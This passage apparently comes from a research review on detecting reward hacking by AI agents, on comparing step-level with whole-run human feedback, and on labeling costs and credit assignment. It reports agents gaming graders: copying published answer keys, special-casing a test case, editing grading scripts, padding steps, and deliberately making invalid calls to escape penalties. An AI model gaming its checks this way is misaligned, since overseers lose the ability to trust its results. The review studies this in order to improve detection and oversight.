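- The task's configuration shows whether the environment made the exploit possible.

In one task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One run inferred the groups from the records and another copied them from a published answer key, but both earned the same reward. The transcript of the second run shows a download, but a rater has to know what the files were to recognize the cheating. In another group of cases, agents tried to exploit weaknesses that the grader did not have. The annotators could resolve these cases only because records from the evaluation system had survived.

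Zheng and colleagues tested how well a model could detect hacking without this additional evidence. They gave it the task, transcript and result for 40 runs, some of them hacked, and asked about each run three times. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacked runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. They conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information for reliable detection. Their full system, which also uses records from the evaluation infrastructure, was tested on a different set of runs. It abstained on one in eight and was right on 96% of the rest.

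Random guessing would be right half the time, so missing evidence can't fully explain the 36.4%. To do worse than chance, the model must have been misled, perhaps by conduct that looked suspicious but was allowed, or have applied a different definition of gaming from the annotators'. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from only 40 runs. The individual cases are better evidence that some gaming can't be identified from a transcript.

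They also help explain why models did so much better on MALT. Reviewers there probably worked mainly from the transcripts, so they would seldom have labeled a hack that left no recognizable sign in them. TRACE is even more limited, since its sessions exist only as text. Its difficulty scale had an option for hacks that required information from outside the trajectory, but a model had written every hack into the session. Good results on such datasets are weak evidence that models can spot gaming that a transcript doesn't reveal.

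In one task from *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to predict labels that were set by coin flips. There is nothing to learn, so a score consistently above 50% can come only from fitting the particular answers in the public test set. Someone who read the transcript without knowing the labels were random might see only an agent trying out models while its score improved, as in any honest project. The researchers' two AI judges were also given the agent's score on fresh data, which the agent never saw. Even so, they agreed much less on this task (a kappa of 0.52) than across all three tasks (0.872). This may be partly because agents often read the test answers and used them to compare models. The researchers had told the judges not to count this as hacking if the submitted solution did not incorporate the leaked answers and scored near chance on fresh data.

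This limit applies to both step-level and episode-level feedback. If nothing in the record reveals that a file holds the answers, a rater who labels all 264 commands is no better informed than one who gives a single verdict. Developers can help both kinds of rater by providing the grader's code, the task's configuration and, where possible, results on fresh data. The test in *BenchShield* used a model. A human expert who knew more about how such benchmarks work might have beaten 36.4%, but even an expert couldn't know a fact that was recorded only in another log.

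### People have not been tested in both formats

People supplied or checked many of the labels in these studies, but the published detection and localization scores come almost entirely from models.

| Study | Hacked runs | Source of the labels | What the labels cover | Who took the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, HackBench | 169 | Models planted or screened for hacks; people audited natural ones and settled disputes | Commands | 8 models |
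| Deshpande and colleagues, TRACE | 268 | A model wrote the sessions; three engineers checked them | Whole runs | 6 models, with some human results |
| METR, MALT | 103 unprompted | People reviewed candidates found by searches | Whole runs | Models |
| Zheng and colleagues, BenchShield | 314 | Three people reviewed each run | Whole runs and the position of each exploit | A model and a partly automated system |

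None of these studies compared step-level and episode-level feedback from human raters on the same hacked runs. *BenchShield* came closest, because its annotators judged whether each run contained gaming and also marked where it happened. But the same people did both tasks with the same evidence, so the results can't show whether they would have missed more gaming if they had done only one. Mohammadi's experiment at a simulated support desk did vary the instructions, but the judge was an AI model. It also compared checking every step with assessing only the final reply, rather than the whole run.

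A direct test would randomly assign people either to label every step or to give one verdict per run. Both groups would need the same mixture of hacked and legitimate runs and the same information about the task and its grader. Researchers could then compare how many hacks each group missed and how many legitimate runs it wrongly flagged. They would also have to decide in advance how to count a step rater who objects to a hacked run but marks the wrong step. That label is good enough for a developer who only wants to discard bad runs, but training on it would penalize the wrong step and not the hack.

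## What each kind of label costs

Such a test would be expensive, because every rater would have to read long runs before judging them. A simple model shows how much of the cost is reading. If a rater reads a run once and then gives one or more verdicts, labeling it costs

$$C = n\,w\left(\frac{L}{v} + k\,t\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters, $w$ their hourly wage, $L$ the length of the run in words, $v$ the reading speed, $k$ the number of verdicts each rater gives and $t$ the time per verdict. $k$ is 1 for episode labels and the number of steps for step labels.

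### Reading time and judging time

The table applies the model to a single rater. The mathematical solution has 11 steps, about the average in PRM800K, and the agent's run has the median length in HackBench. The assumed speeds are 250 words per minute for reading and 20 seconds per verdict. The solution's length of 250 words and the figure of six characters per word in the run are also assumptions.

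| | Mathematical solution | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 steps, 250 words | 264 commands, 177,000 words |
| Reading | 1 min | 11 h 48 min |
| Verdicts on every step | 3 min 40 s | 1 h 28 min |
| Total with one verdict | 1 min 20 s | 11 h 48 min |
| Total with step verdicts | 4 min 40 s | 13 h 16 min |

On these assumptions, labeling every step of the solution takes three and a half times as long as giving one verdict on it. For the agent's run, step labels add only 12% to the time. At $20 an hour, they raise the cost from about $236 to $265, so a developer who has already paid someone to read the whole run should usually ask for step labels too.

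Reading still takes a lot of time. PRM800K covers 75,000 solutions, and step labels for as many agent runs of this length would take about a million hours, even with one rater per run. Labeling the steps of a long run is quick only if raters skip the context. A rater who judged each command in isolation could finish in an hour and a half, plus the time to read the commands themselves, but would miss any gaming that depends on other steps. Dividing the steps among many people would increase the total time. If 264 people each judged one command after reading everything before it, each would read half the run on average, and together they would spend more than 1,500 hours.

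Choosing between two runs takes longer than any other single judgement, almost 24 hours, because the rater has to read both. Ranking four runs of the same task reduces this to about eight hours per choice, because the rater reads each run once and the ranking contains six pairwise choices, though they are not independent judgements. *CodeTracer* (2026) applied a similar idea to step labels by giving each annotator all the runs of a task, from 15 combinations of model and agent software, so the annotator had to learn the task only once. Two people labeled 15% of the runs, and their agreement on the critical step was moderately good (a kappa of 0.73).

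The conclusion that reading takes most of the rater's time depends on two of the assumptions: how long each verdict takes and how much of the run the rater reads. If verdicts took more than 2.7 minutes on average, judging 264 commands would take longer than reading the run. Many commands only list files or check on a job, so the average may well stay below that. The amount read matters more. If a rater could safely skip 90% of the run, much of which is terminal output, reading would take about 70 minutes and step verdicts would more than double the total. But it is hard to know what is safe to skip, because the typical hacked run contains only one hacking command.

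### Measured times

The best measurements for agents come from datasets of errors, not of gaming. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through 148 runs. They examined each recorded operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and noted the type, evidence and severity of any errors. They also rated each whole run on four scales, so every run received both step-level and episode-level feedback. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four 20-minute rounds.

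In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for much less. Three experts labeled 184 failed runs by teams of agents, naming only the decisive error in each, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

| Study | What people labeled | First pass, per run | With all checks, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, web research | Errors in about 8 operations | 30 min | 110 min |
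| Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, software repair | Errors in about 33 operations | 40 min | 120 min |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | One decisive step | Not reported | 27.5 min |
| Pandit and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness of about 9 steps | Not reported | 150 min |

The software runs had four times as many operations as the web research runs but took only a third longer to label. This is consistent with each extra verdict adding little labeling time, although the two groups of runs also differed in other ways.

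The software figures also provide a rough test of the model's 13-hour estimate. At about 1.2 minutes per operation, a first pass over 264 commands would take a little over five hours. With all the checks, at 3.7 minutes per operation, the work would take about 16 hours. The estimate lies between the two.

But the annotators can't have read everything. The raw record of a software run averaged 617,000 tokens, which would take more than a day to read at 250 words per minute, and they finished in 40 minutes. Much of such a record is probably metadata or repeated text. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues also didn't tell the annotators to verify facts outside the record, which they acknowledge would have taken longer. When an agent in the study by Zhang, Yin and colleagues failed to find a fact, however, the experts visited the websites it had used to see whether the information was there.

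Both studies probably understate how much work it takes to label long runs. For one system, Zhang, Yin and colleagues left out all but 30 of the GAIA benchmark questions because the system's long logs were too complex to annotate. Even on the remaining runs, the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

The annotators for *TRAIL* earned $12.66 per run, or about $19 to $25 an hour for the first pass. The four rounds of checking took at least twice as long as the labeling and changed only 5–6% of the operations reviewed. This low rate suggests the labels are reliable, but the checkers saw what the annotators had written, so they may have accepted some mistakes they would not have made themselves.

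*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, at a wage of $20 an hour, labeling cost $38 per run for *TRAIL* and $9.20 for the dataset of decisive errors. A third dataset, labeled mainly by OpenAI's model o1, cost $1.80 per run in model fees, plus an unknown amount of human checking. *MAADBench*'s own labels cost almost nothing because each task was built from small puzzles with known answers, so a program could check every action. But this method only works for tasks built this way, and the program would mark an action correct even if the agent had copied an answer it was supposed to work out.

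Judging can also be slow when there is little to read. The experts who graded competition proofs for Pandit and colleagues averaged about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. Deciding whether a research agent's command is a legitimate correction or exploits the test data might take just as long. If so, a developer would save money by having a generalist pick out the few doubtful commands and an expert judge only those.

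Models draft labels far more cheaply than people do. In *Annotrace*, the labeling tool that Huang and colleagues built, a model drafts the labels for a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call. This saves people most of the work of judging a run but little of the work of reading it, because they still have to read the run to check the draft properly.

### Stopping at the first mistake

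The table overstates the extra time that step labels take in mathematics, because it gives the episode-level rater only 20 seconds to judge a whole solution. Without a known answer to compare against, a rater must check every step to responsibly call a solution correct, and must find a mistake to call it wrong. As Lightman and colleagues point out, judging a solution therefore amounts to finding its first mistake. A rater who has found it can report its position with almost no extra work, so if labeling stops there, step labels and whole-solution verdicts take about the same effort.

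Lightman and colleagues first tried a more laborious procedure. Labelers judged several possible next steps at each point of a solution, and could write their own if all were bad. The solution then continued from one of the acceptable steps. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions ran long, with reasonable remarks that made little progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the dataset before the researchers switched to complete solutions.

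Part of this saving also applies to gaming. A rater who decides that a run is gamed because the agent edited the grading script already knows which step to mark, so marking it takes little extra work. This doesn't apply to aggregate gaming, which may have no single step to mark.

Stopping early saves much less. The rater would have to stop at the first hack, not the first mistake, or a mistyped command near the start could end the labeling before any gaming began. In the runs that people labeled for *BenchShield*, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through. Stopping there would save about 40% of the reading on a gamed run, but nothing on an honest one, which the rater has to read to the end. If 4% of runs were gamed, the total saving would be less than 2%. The rater would also miss any later hacks and wouldn't see whether the agent undid the first one.

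### Choosing what to label

The other way to reduce labeling in mathematics was to label mostly convincing wrong answers, meaning those the current reward model rated highly. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these answers, so a person's labels were sure to correct it somewhere. Labeling an obvious mistake improves a reward model little.

Lightman and colleagues used small reward models to estimate the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. They trained one model on a single solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. From these they picked a set in which 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Training on this set was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on a random sample, so 100 labeled solutions from it were about as useful as 260 random ones.

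People might save less time than the factor of 2.6 suggests, because it compares numbers of solutions rather than hours. The labels in the experiment came from a large reward model, which takes no longer over a subtle mistake than over an obvious one. A person probably takes longer to judge a convincing wrong answer. The gain also seemed to shrink in the largest set. When the researchers tried retraining the selecting model during collection, the process became unstable and the results were no better.

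This method of selection would do harm when the problem is gaming, because it relies on the outcome check to identify failures, and gamed runs pass that check. In the booking program, the agent that accepted only one leap day made all the tests pass, so a search for convincing failures would miss that run and send raters honest attempts that went wrong.

The method could work with a second measure of success that the agent could neither see nor influence, such as hidden tests on other leap years. Runs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones would correspond to convincing wrong answers. A developer who has good hidden tests can also use them directly to decide the reward, so people would be most useful where hidden tests are too expensive to run on every episode, or where a failure could be either gaming or an honest mistake.

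### When gaming is rare

HackBench gives a sense of how few labels would fall on an actual hack if the runs and steps were chosen at random. Its 169 runs contain 60,468 commands, of which 1,312 (2.2%) are hacks. But every run in HackBench is hacked. Suppose that in ordinary training only 4% of runs are, and that they have the same length as the rest and the same density of hacks. The number of hacks among 1,000 random commands would then be

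$$1{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.022 \approx 0.9$$

A rater who spent 20 seconds on each of those 1,000 commands would work for about five and a half hours and see about one hack, which they might not recognize without its context.

Even this is optimistic, because a few runs with hundreds of hacking commands raise the average. In the median hacked run, hacks make up 0.6% of the commands, and at that density a rater would see one hack in roughly 4,000 commands. (Since Li and colleagues had a model plant most of the hacks, these densities partly reflect how the researchers built the benchmark.)

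Raters who read whole runs would find one hacked run in every 25, which would take about 300 hours of reading. Labeling the steps in all 25 runs would raise this to about 330 hours. With either kind of label, nearly all the money is spent checking work that turns out to be honest. Those labels have some use, because training a reward model also requires examples of good steps, but most would be for routine commands that the model already rates correctly.

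Screening runs with a model first greatly reduces the time a person needs to find each hacked run. If 40 of 1,000 runs were hacked, a monitor as good as METR's best ones would flag about 34 of them, along with 48 honest runs. A person could read these 82 runs in about 970 hours, or 28 hours per hacked run found, compared with 300 hours per hacked run without screening. The actual time saved would probably be smaller, because METR had instructed the model to misbehave in most of the bad runs it reviewed.

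Screening also affects what raters can teach a reward model. Raters would never see the six hacked runs that the monitor missed, and those might well be the ones where human judgement would have added most. Li and colleagues used a model in this way to look for natural hacks, choosing the configuration that missed the fewest in a pilot study. The model read each run in eight separate chunks, so it could easily have missed a hack whose evidence was split between two chunks. Sending raters a small random sample of the unflagged runs would show how much a monitor misses, but at 300 hours or more per hacked run, even a small sample would take a lot of rater time.

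### What quick approvals are worth

The cheapest human step labels come from permission requests. Many coding agents already ask the user before they run a command or change a file, and each answer is a foresight rating that costs the developer nothing.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

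A test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. The blog Hyrax, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for automatic approval, but the gap is very large.

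If a developer used approvals of this quality as step labels, about 86% of the dangerous commands would count as good steps. In a run of 264 commands, four fifths of the requests would come after the fiftieth, when people are least likely to catch a dangerous one. People might catch gaming even less often, because many hacks look like ordinary work, while a command that deletes files at least looks risky.

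Besides fatigue, a lack of information can lead reviewers to approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive rater would make the same mistake if they saw only the command.

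Clear descriptions help people judge an agent's actions, but people still approve many that overstep the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Each request described the action in plain language. The 34 people who had to approve every action took about eight seconds over each of 18 requests. They approved 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it, which were of seven kinds, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

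Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Almost nine in ten people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers might welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. The study also gives little evidence that fewer requests lead to better answers. In another group, a model handled the safer actions and people answered only ten requests. They spent about 12 seconds on each and still approved 46% of the overreach.

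People seem more critical of plans than of single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That may be right, but users can also reject a plan because they changed their minds or want something done differently, so rejection rates don't measure attention alone.

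Paid raters may be more careful than users who want to get on with their work, though paying per label would reward speed. Developers can measure the difference by mixing in steps whose correct label they already know. Lightman and colleagues did this with 10 to 20 problems in each round of labeling. For agents, the planted steps would have to include hacks that look like ordinary commands. Some should come late in a long run, where attention appears weakest in the permission data.

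## How labels become credit for single steps

Training has to turn people's labels into an adjustment for each step of a run. Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the result. If people judge only the whole episode, the training method has to work this out from a single verdict. Step labels provide some of this information directly, but combining them into a reward can create new ways for the agent to game the task.

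### One verdict, six steps

In a widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares the results. If attempt $i$ gets the score $R_i$, every step in it receives the same credit, or *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In the shop task, a customer wants a refund for a kettle and a new delivery address for another order. A rater reads four runs, accepts two (score 1) and rejects two (score 0). The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so every step of an accepted run gets +1 and every step of a rejected run gets −1. The table shows the run in which the agent wrongly offered a refund and then withdrew the offer.

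| Step | Credit if the rater accepts the run | Credit if the rater rejects it | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order; the database times out | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the order another way | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3. Offers a refund the shop doesn't allow | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4. Asks which card should receive it | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5. Changes the address on the other order | +1 | −1 | +1 |
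| 6. Withdraws the offer | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Training reinforces the mistaken offer if the rater accepts the run, and discourages the address change that the customer asked for if the rater rejects it. Step labels let training discourage the offer and reinforce the address change, provided that each label affects only its own step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the labels of later steps to each step's own label, which would give step 4 a credit of −1 + 1 + 1 = +1.

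Episode verdicts can still teach an agent which steps matter, because luck averages out across runs. A step that is equally common in accepted and rejected runs gets as much positive credit as negative. But this can take many runs, whereas a reliable step label could identify the better way to handle a step in one run. Suppose one way of handling a step raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 60%. The agent would need about 200 runs with each option before the difference in average credit was twice its standard error. If the chance rose only to 51%, it would need about 20,000 runs with each.

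*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a user asks a search agent who a man's paternal grandfather is. The agent sensibly searches for the father first, but then gives the father's name as its answer. Training on the final answer alone discourages the good search along with the wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to score each tool call. The labels came from the AI model DeepSeek-R1. In a sample of 100 runs, human annotators judged about 89% of the labels correct. The researchers then trained a small search agent with several kinds of reward and measured its average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

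| Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Check of the final answer only | 32.8% |
| A model's score for the whole run | 29.9% |
| Scores for the calls, combined into one score for the run | 33.6% |
| Scores for the calls, each given at its own call, plus the answer check | 34.9% |

The last two rows use the same reward model, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of placing credit on the right step. The gain is only 1.3 percentage points, some of which may be due to chance. The whole-run scores that performed poorly also came from a model, and a person's verdict might have worked better.

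### How much data total scores require

In principle, an agent may learn almost as efficiently from whole-run scores as from step scores. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from a reward on each step with learning from only the total reward. They call the second case outcome supervision, but the total covers everything the agent did, so it is closer to an episode-level score than to an outcome check.

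Their method estimates step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then trains as if someone had rated every step. The danger is that errors can cancel out. The estimates might be 5 too high at one step and 5 too low at another, and still give the right total. A new agent that took only the first of those steps would then look much better than it was.

Jia and colleagues prove that such errors stay under control if different runs pass through the same situations. Suppose many runs reach the same situation in different ways and then continue in different ways. If the error in the first part varied a lot from run to run, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the estimate would no longer fit the data. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a new agent is at most proportional to

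$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $n$ is the number of rated runs, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new agent's behavior. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new agent takes the action to how often the agent that produced the data took it. According to this formula, the number of runs needed grows as a power of their length, not exponentially, and doubling the length could require eight times as many runs.

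For this result to hold, the runs must exist before training begins, the data must cover what the new agent will do, and the total must be a sum of fixed step rewards that each depend only on the current situation and action. Jia and colleagues leave to future work the case where the agent gathers new runs as it learns.

Language-model agents fit the coverage condition poorly. Suppose the original agent chose between two actions at random at each of 24 steps, and the new agent always takes the first. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, $C$ is only 2. But a language model usually sees the entire history, so two runs that differed at step 1 are still in different situations at step 24. The new agent's final situation is $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as likely as it was in the data, so $C$ is that large. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage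 disappears when each situation contains the whole run.

A developer can't easily leave the history out of a situation, because the right reward for a step may depend on earlier steps. When an agent deletes five tests, for example, the fifth deletion may deserve a negative reward only because the other four are gone. The step rewards can reflect this if the situation records the earlier deletions, but recording more history makes runs less likely to share situations.

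Jia and colleagues also extend the result to choices between two runs, assuming that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. This multiplies the bound by a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the highest possible total. At $V = 5$, $e^{2V}$ alone is about 22,000. When the totals are far apart, raters almost always choose the better run, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

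### Yes or no, or a score

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study options between one rating per step and one per episode. They divide each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, and a simulated rater judges each segment. They measure how much less reward the agent earns over all of training than the best possible agent would.

When the rater can say only yes or no, the chance of a yes is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the segment's total reward. The upper bound on the agent's loss then contains the factor

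$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. The table gives the factor for an episode of 24 steps with $r_{\max} = 1$. It also shows how often the rater would say yes to a segment with the highest possible reward and to one with 10% less.

| Segments | Steps per segment | Yes to the best segment | Yes to one 10% worse | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
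| 1 | 24 | 99.999999996% | 99.99999996% | about 163,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.75% | 99.55% | about 20 |
| 24 | 1 | 73.1% | 71.1% | about 1.6 |

A rater who gives one verdict per episode approves of both versions essentially every time, so the ratings don't help the agent improve. If the rater judges each step instead, the approval rates differ by two percentage points, which the agent can detect after enough ratings.

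When the rater reports the sum of the rewards in each segment, the number of segments hardly matters for estimating the total reward of a run. More segments give the agent more observations, but each covers less of the episode, and the two effects roughly cancel. A developer who can collect only one judgement per run may therefore get more from a graded score than from a pass or fail. However, in the theory the reported sum is correct on average, and a person may be unable to add up the value of 24 steps accurately.

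The factor of 163,000 comes from an upper bound, which guarantees that a particular algorithm will do no worse than a certain amount. The algorithm may do far better, so the factor doesn't mean that a single verdict per run requires 163,000 times as many labels. Du and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which shows that every algorithm will have exponential losses on some tasks, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks are among them. For one segment of 24 steps, the lower bound applies only after more than 700 million episodes for every combination of situation and action, which is far more than any project with human raters will collect.

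The result also depends on the rater never adjusting their standard. A person who saw many excellent runs would probably start rejecting the less impressive ones, which would make the verdicts informative again. Still, the problem is realistic, because a pass-or-fail verdict can't distinguish two runs that both pass easily.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) extends these results to tasks with too many situations to list by describing each situation and action with a fixed set of features. The same exponential factor appears. The paper also allows segments of different lengths. Under this analysis, equal segments are best, because each segment adds a term that grows exponentially with its length. With $r_{\max} = 1$ again, splitting 24 steps into segments of 3, 3, 3 and 15 makes the main length-dependent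 factor about 45 times as large as splitting them into four segments of 6.

The analysis assumes that a segment's boundaries don't affect how well the rater understands it, so it doesn't imply that people should rate agents' work in equal pieces. A person would probably give better judgements if each segment covered a meaningful unit, such as finding a bug or writing the fix. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments.

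In their simulations, dividing the episode into more segments greatly reduced losses with yes-or-no ratings but made only a slight difference with sums. Most of these simulations used 24 steps, 20,000 episodes and 20 repetitions, but $r_{\max}$ was only 0.1. The exponential factor therefore ranged from about 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24, so the results match the direction the theory predicts but don't test the extreme case in the table. Du and colleagues used 100 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, which makes the theoretical factor enormous, and losses rose steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. In both studies, the simulated raters followed the assumed formula exactly.

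### Deriving step credit from results

Several recent methods estimate credit for each step from the results of whole runs, without step labels. They use outcome checks or automatic scores, but a human verdict on each run could replace these.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several attempts at the same task and looks for steps they share. Two steps count as the same if the recent history, the action and the result all match. SALT gives matching steps the average of their credits and leaves the credit for other steps unchanged. In the example with two accepted and two rejected runs, a step that appears in all four gets (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0. A step that appears in both accepted runs and one rejected run gets about +0.33.

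Adding SALT to GRPO raised success on simulated household tasks from 81.8% to 85.2% for a small model and from 72.5% to 77.8% for a larger one. But with a similar training method, the larger model's success on a shopping task fell slightly, from 76.8% to 75.2%. SALT also needs enough attempts to find useful overlaps, and plain GRPO did slightly better when there were only four.

Steps that appear in only one run keep that run's credit, even if they were pointless. Deciding which steps match is harder when actions are free text. In one environment, the researchers treated steps as equivalent if a language model's numerical representations of them were similar enough. An edit that accepts every leap year might look very similar to one that accepts only 29 February 2024, and averaging their credit would hide the most important difference between them.

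Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *T2SPO*, estimate how far the agent is from finishing. They record how many turns remained at each point in earlier successful runs, and a pretrained model uses these examples to predict the remaining distance in a new run. The credit for a step is based on how much the prediction falls:

$$F_t = \hat d_t - \gamma\,\hat d_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a step that reduces the predicted distance from nine turns to six gets a credit of +3, and one that increases it from six to eight gets −2. Adding this credit to GRPO improved overall success on household and shopping tasks for models of two sizes.

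A method like this could strongly reinforce gaming if the outcome check accepts it. Suppose an honest repair of the booking program usually takes another 12 turns, while special-casing one leap day makes the tests pass in two. Once the earlier successes include some gamed runs, the special-casing edit will appear to save ten turns. It may then receive more credit than any honest step, in which case the finer credit assignment helps the agent learn to cheat.

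Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, start from pairs of runs in which one is better than the other. They train a second model to favor the actions in the better runs. A step's reward depends on how much more likely this model is to take the action than the agent was before its latest update:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

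$\beta$ sets the scale of the reward. If the second model gives an action a probability of 0.4 and the agent gave it 0.2, the reward is positive. This method is the easiest of the three to combine with human comparisons of whole runs, but the experiments used automatic scores to rank the runs. If a person comparing runs overlooked gaming by the agent, the mistake would carry over into the step rewards.

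### Adding up rewards encourages padding

The simplest way for a developer to combine step scores is to add them, but an agent can then increase its total by taking more steps. If each reasonable lookup earns +1, an agent that consults 20 records before issuing a refund earns more than one that finds the right record immediately. An agent can also raise its total by splitting a single edit into five smaller ones.

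Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described a version of this problem in 2012. People training agents often give more positive rewards than negative ones. An agent may then repeat a loop of behavior whose rewards add up to a positive total, instead of completing the task. Knox and Stone called such a loop a *positive circuit*.

Ma and colleagues found that their search agent made unnecessary calls when they rewarded only the quality of each call. It averaged 3.96 calls per question, compared with 2.75 when the reward model gave a call credit only if it was both well made and necessary. The average was between 3.93 and 3.99 on all seven sets of questions, so the agent searched about four times whether the questions were easy or hard. Accuracy dropped to 31.1%, below the 32.8% for training on final answers alone.

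Requiring each step to be necessary prevents the simplest padding. But a rater often needs to see the rest of the run to tell whether a step was necessary, since the twentieth lookup may look as sensible as the first.

Developers can also limit padding by giving step scores little weight compared with the final result. Ma and colleagues got their best accuracy, 34.9%, with a weight of 0.05 under one training method. Raising the weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, which was worse than using no step scores.

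### Penalties encourage doing less

Negative step rewards can teach an agent to give up early. Suppose that on a hard task, 40% of an agent's steps would earn +1 and 60% would earn −1. Each step then has an expected reward of −0.2, so a ten-step attempt has an expected total of −2. An agent that gives up immediately gets 0. A reward for success would have to be large and likely enough to outweigh the expected loss from trying.

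A penalty can also arise unintentionally. Ma and colleagues scored tool calls between 0 and 1, so no score was negative. But GRPO subtracts an average from each score, and at first they used the average of all calls across a group of attempts. Suppose the first, second and third calls typically score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, because early mistakes make later calls less useful. The average is 0.7, so a typical third call counts as −0.2 before scaling. The agent can avoid this penalty by making fewer calls.

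In the experiments, agents trained this way averaged 2.36 calls per question. When training compared each call only with calls at the same position in other attempts, agents averaged 2.72 calls, and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. Comparing calls by position removes the general disadvantage of later calls, but the third call in one run may still come in a much harder situation than the third call in another.

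The coding company Cursor described in 2026 how it trained its commercial model Composer on users' reactions. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which a tool call was invalid, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

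### Multiplying scores penalizes length

Lightman and colleagues ranked mathematical solutions by multiplying their step scores, and Ma and colleagues ranked search attempts the same way. For long agent runs, the product becomes very small even when every step is good. If each step scores 0.98, the product is

$$0.98^{5} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{264} \approx 0.005$$

The second number is for a run of median length in HackBench. A five-step run with four good steps and one suspicious step that scores 0.5 would get 0.46, over 90 times the longer run's score. Training on the product would therefore teach the agent to take a questionable shortcut instead of doing a long task carefully.

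A developer can remove the effect of length by taking the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power of one over the number of steps. Both flawless runs then score 0.98. But this hides a rare hack. If one of the 264 steps scores 0.01 and the others 0.98, the geometric mean falls only to 0.96. In practice, random variation in the ratings could easily be larger than that drop.

### Scoring a run by its worst step

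*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes another solution. Its method, PURE, values a step by the lowest reward from that point on, instead of the sum of those rewards. An agent gains nothing from adding more good steps, and a single hack lowers the score of a long run as much as that of a short one. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, training with sums collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum reached about the same accuracy as training on checked answers, with 30% as many training steps. Some gaming of the reward remained, and using checked answers for a tenth of the data reduced it further.

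Like the product, the minimum still counts a mistake after the agent has repaired it. In the kettle run, the minimum stays at −1 after the agent withdraws the offer, just as if the agent had never corrected itself. A developer could let raters change the label for a mistake once the agent has repaired it, but then the agent might not be penalized for temporary harm.

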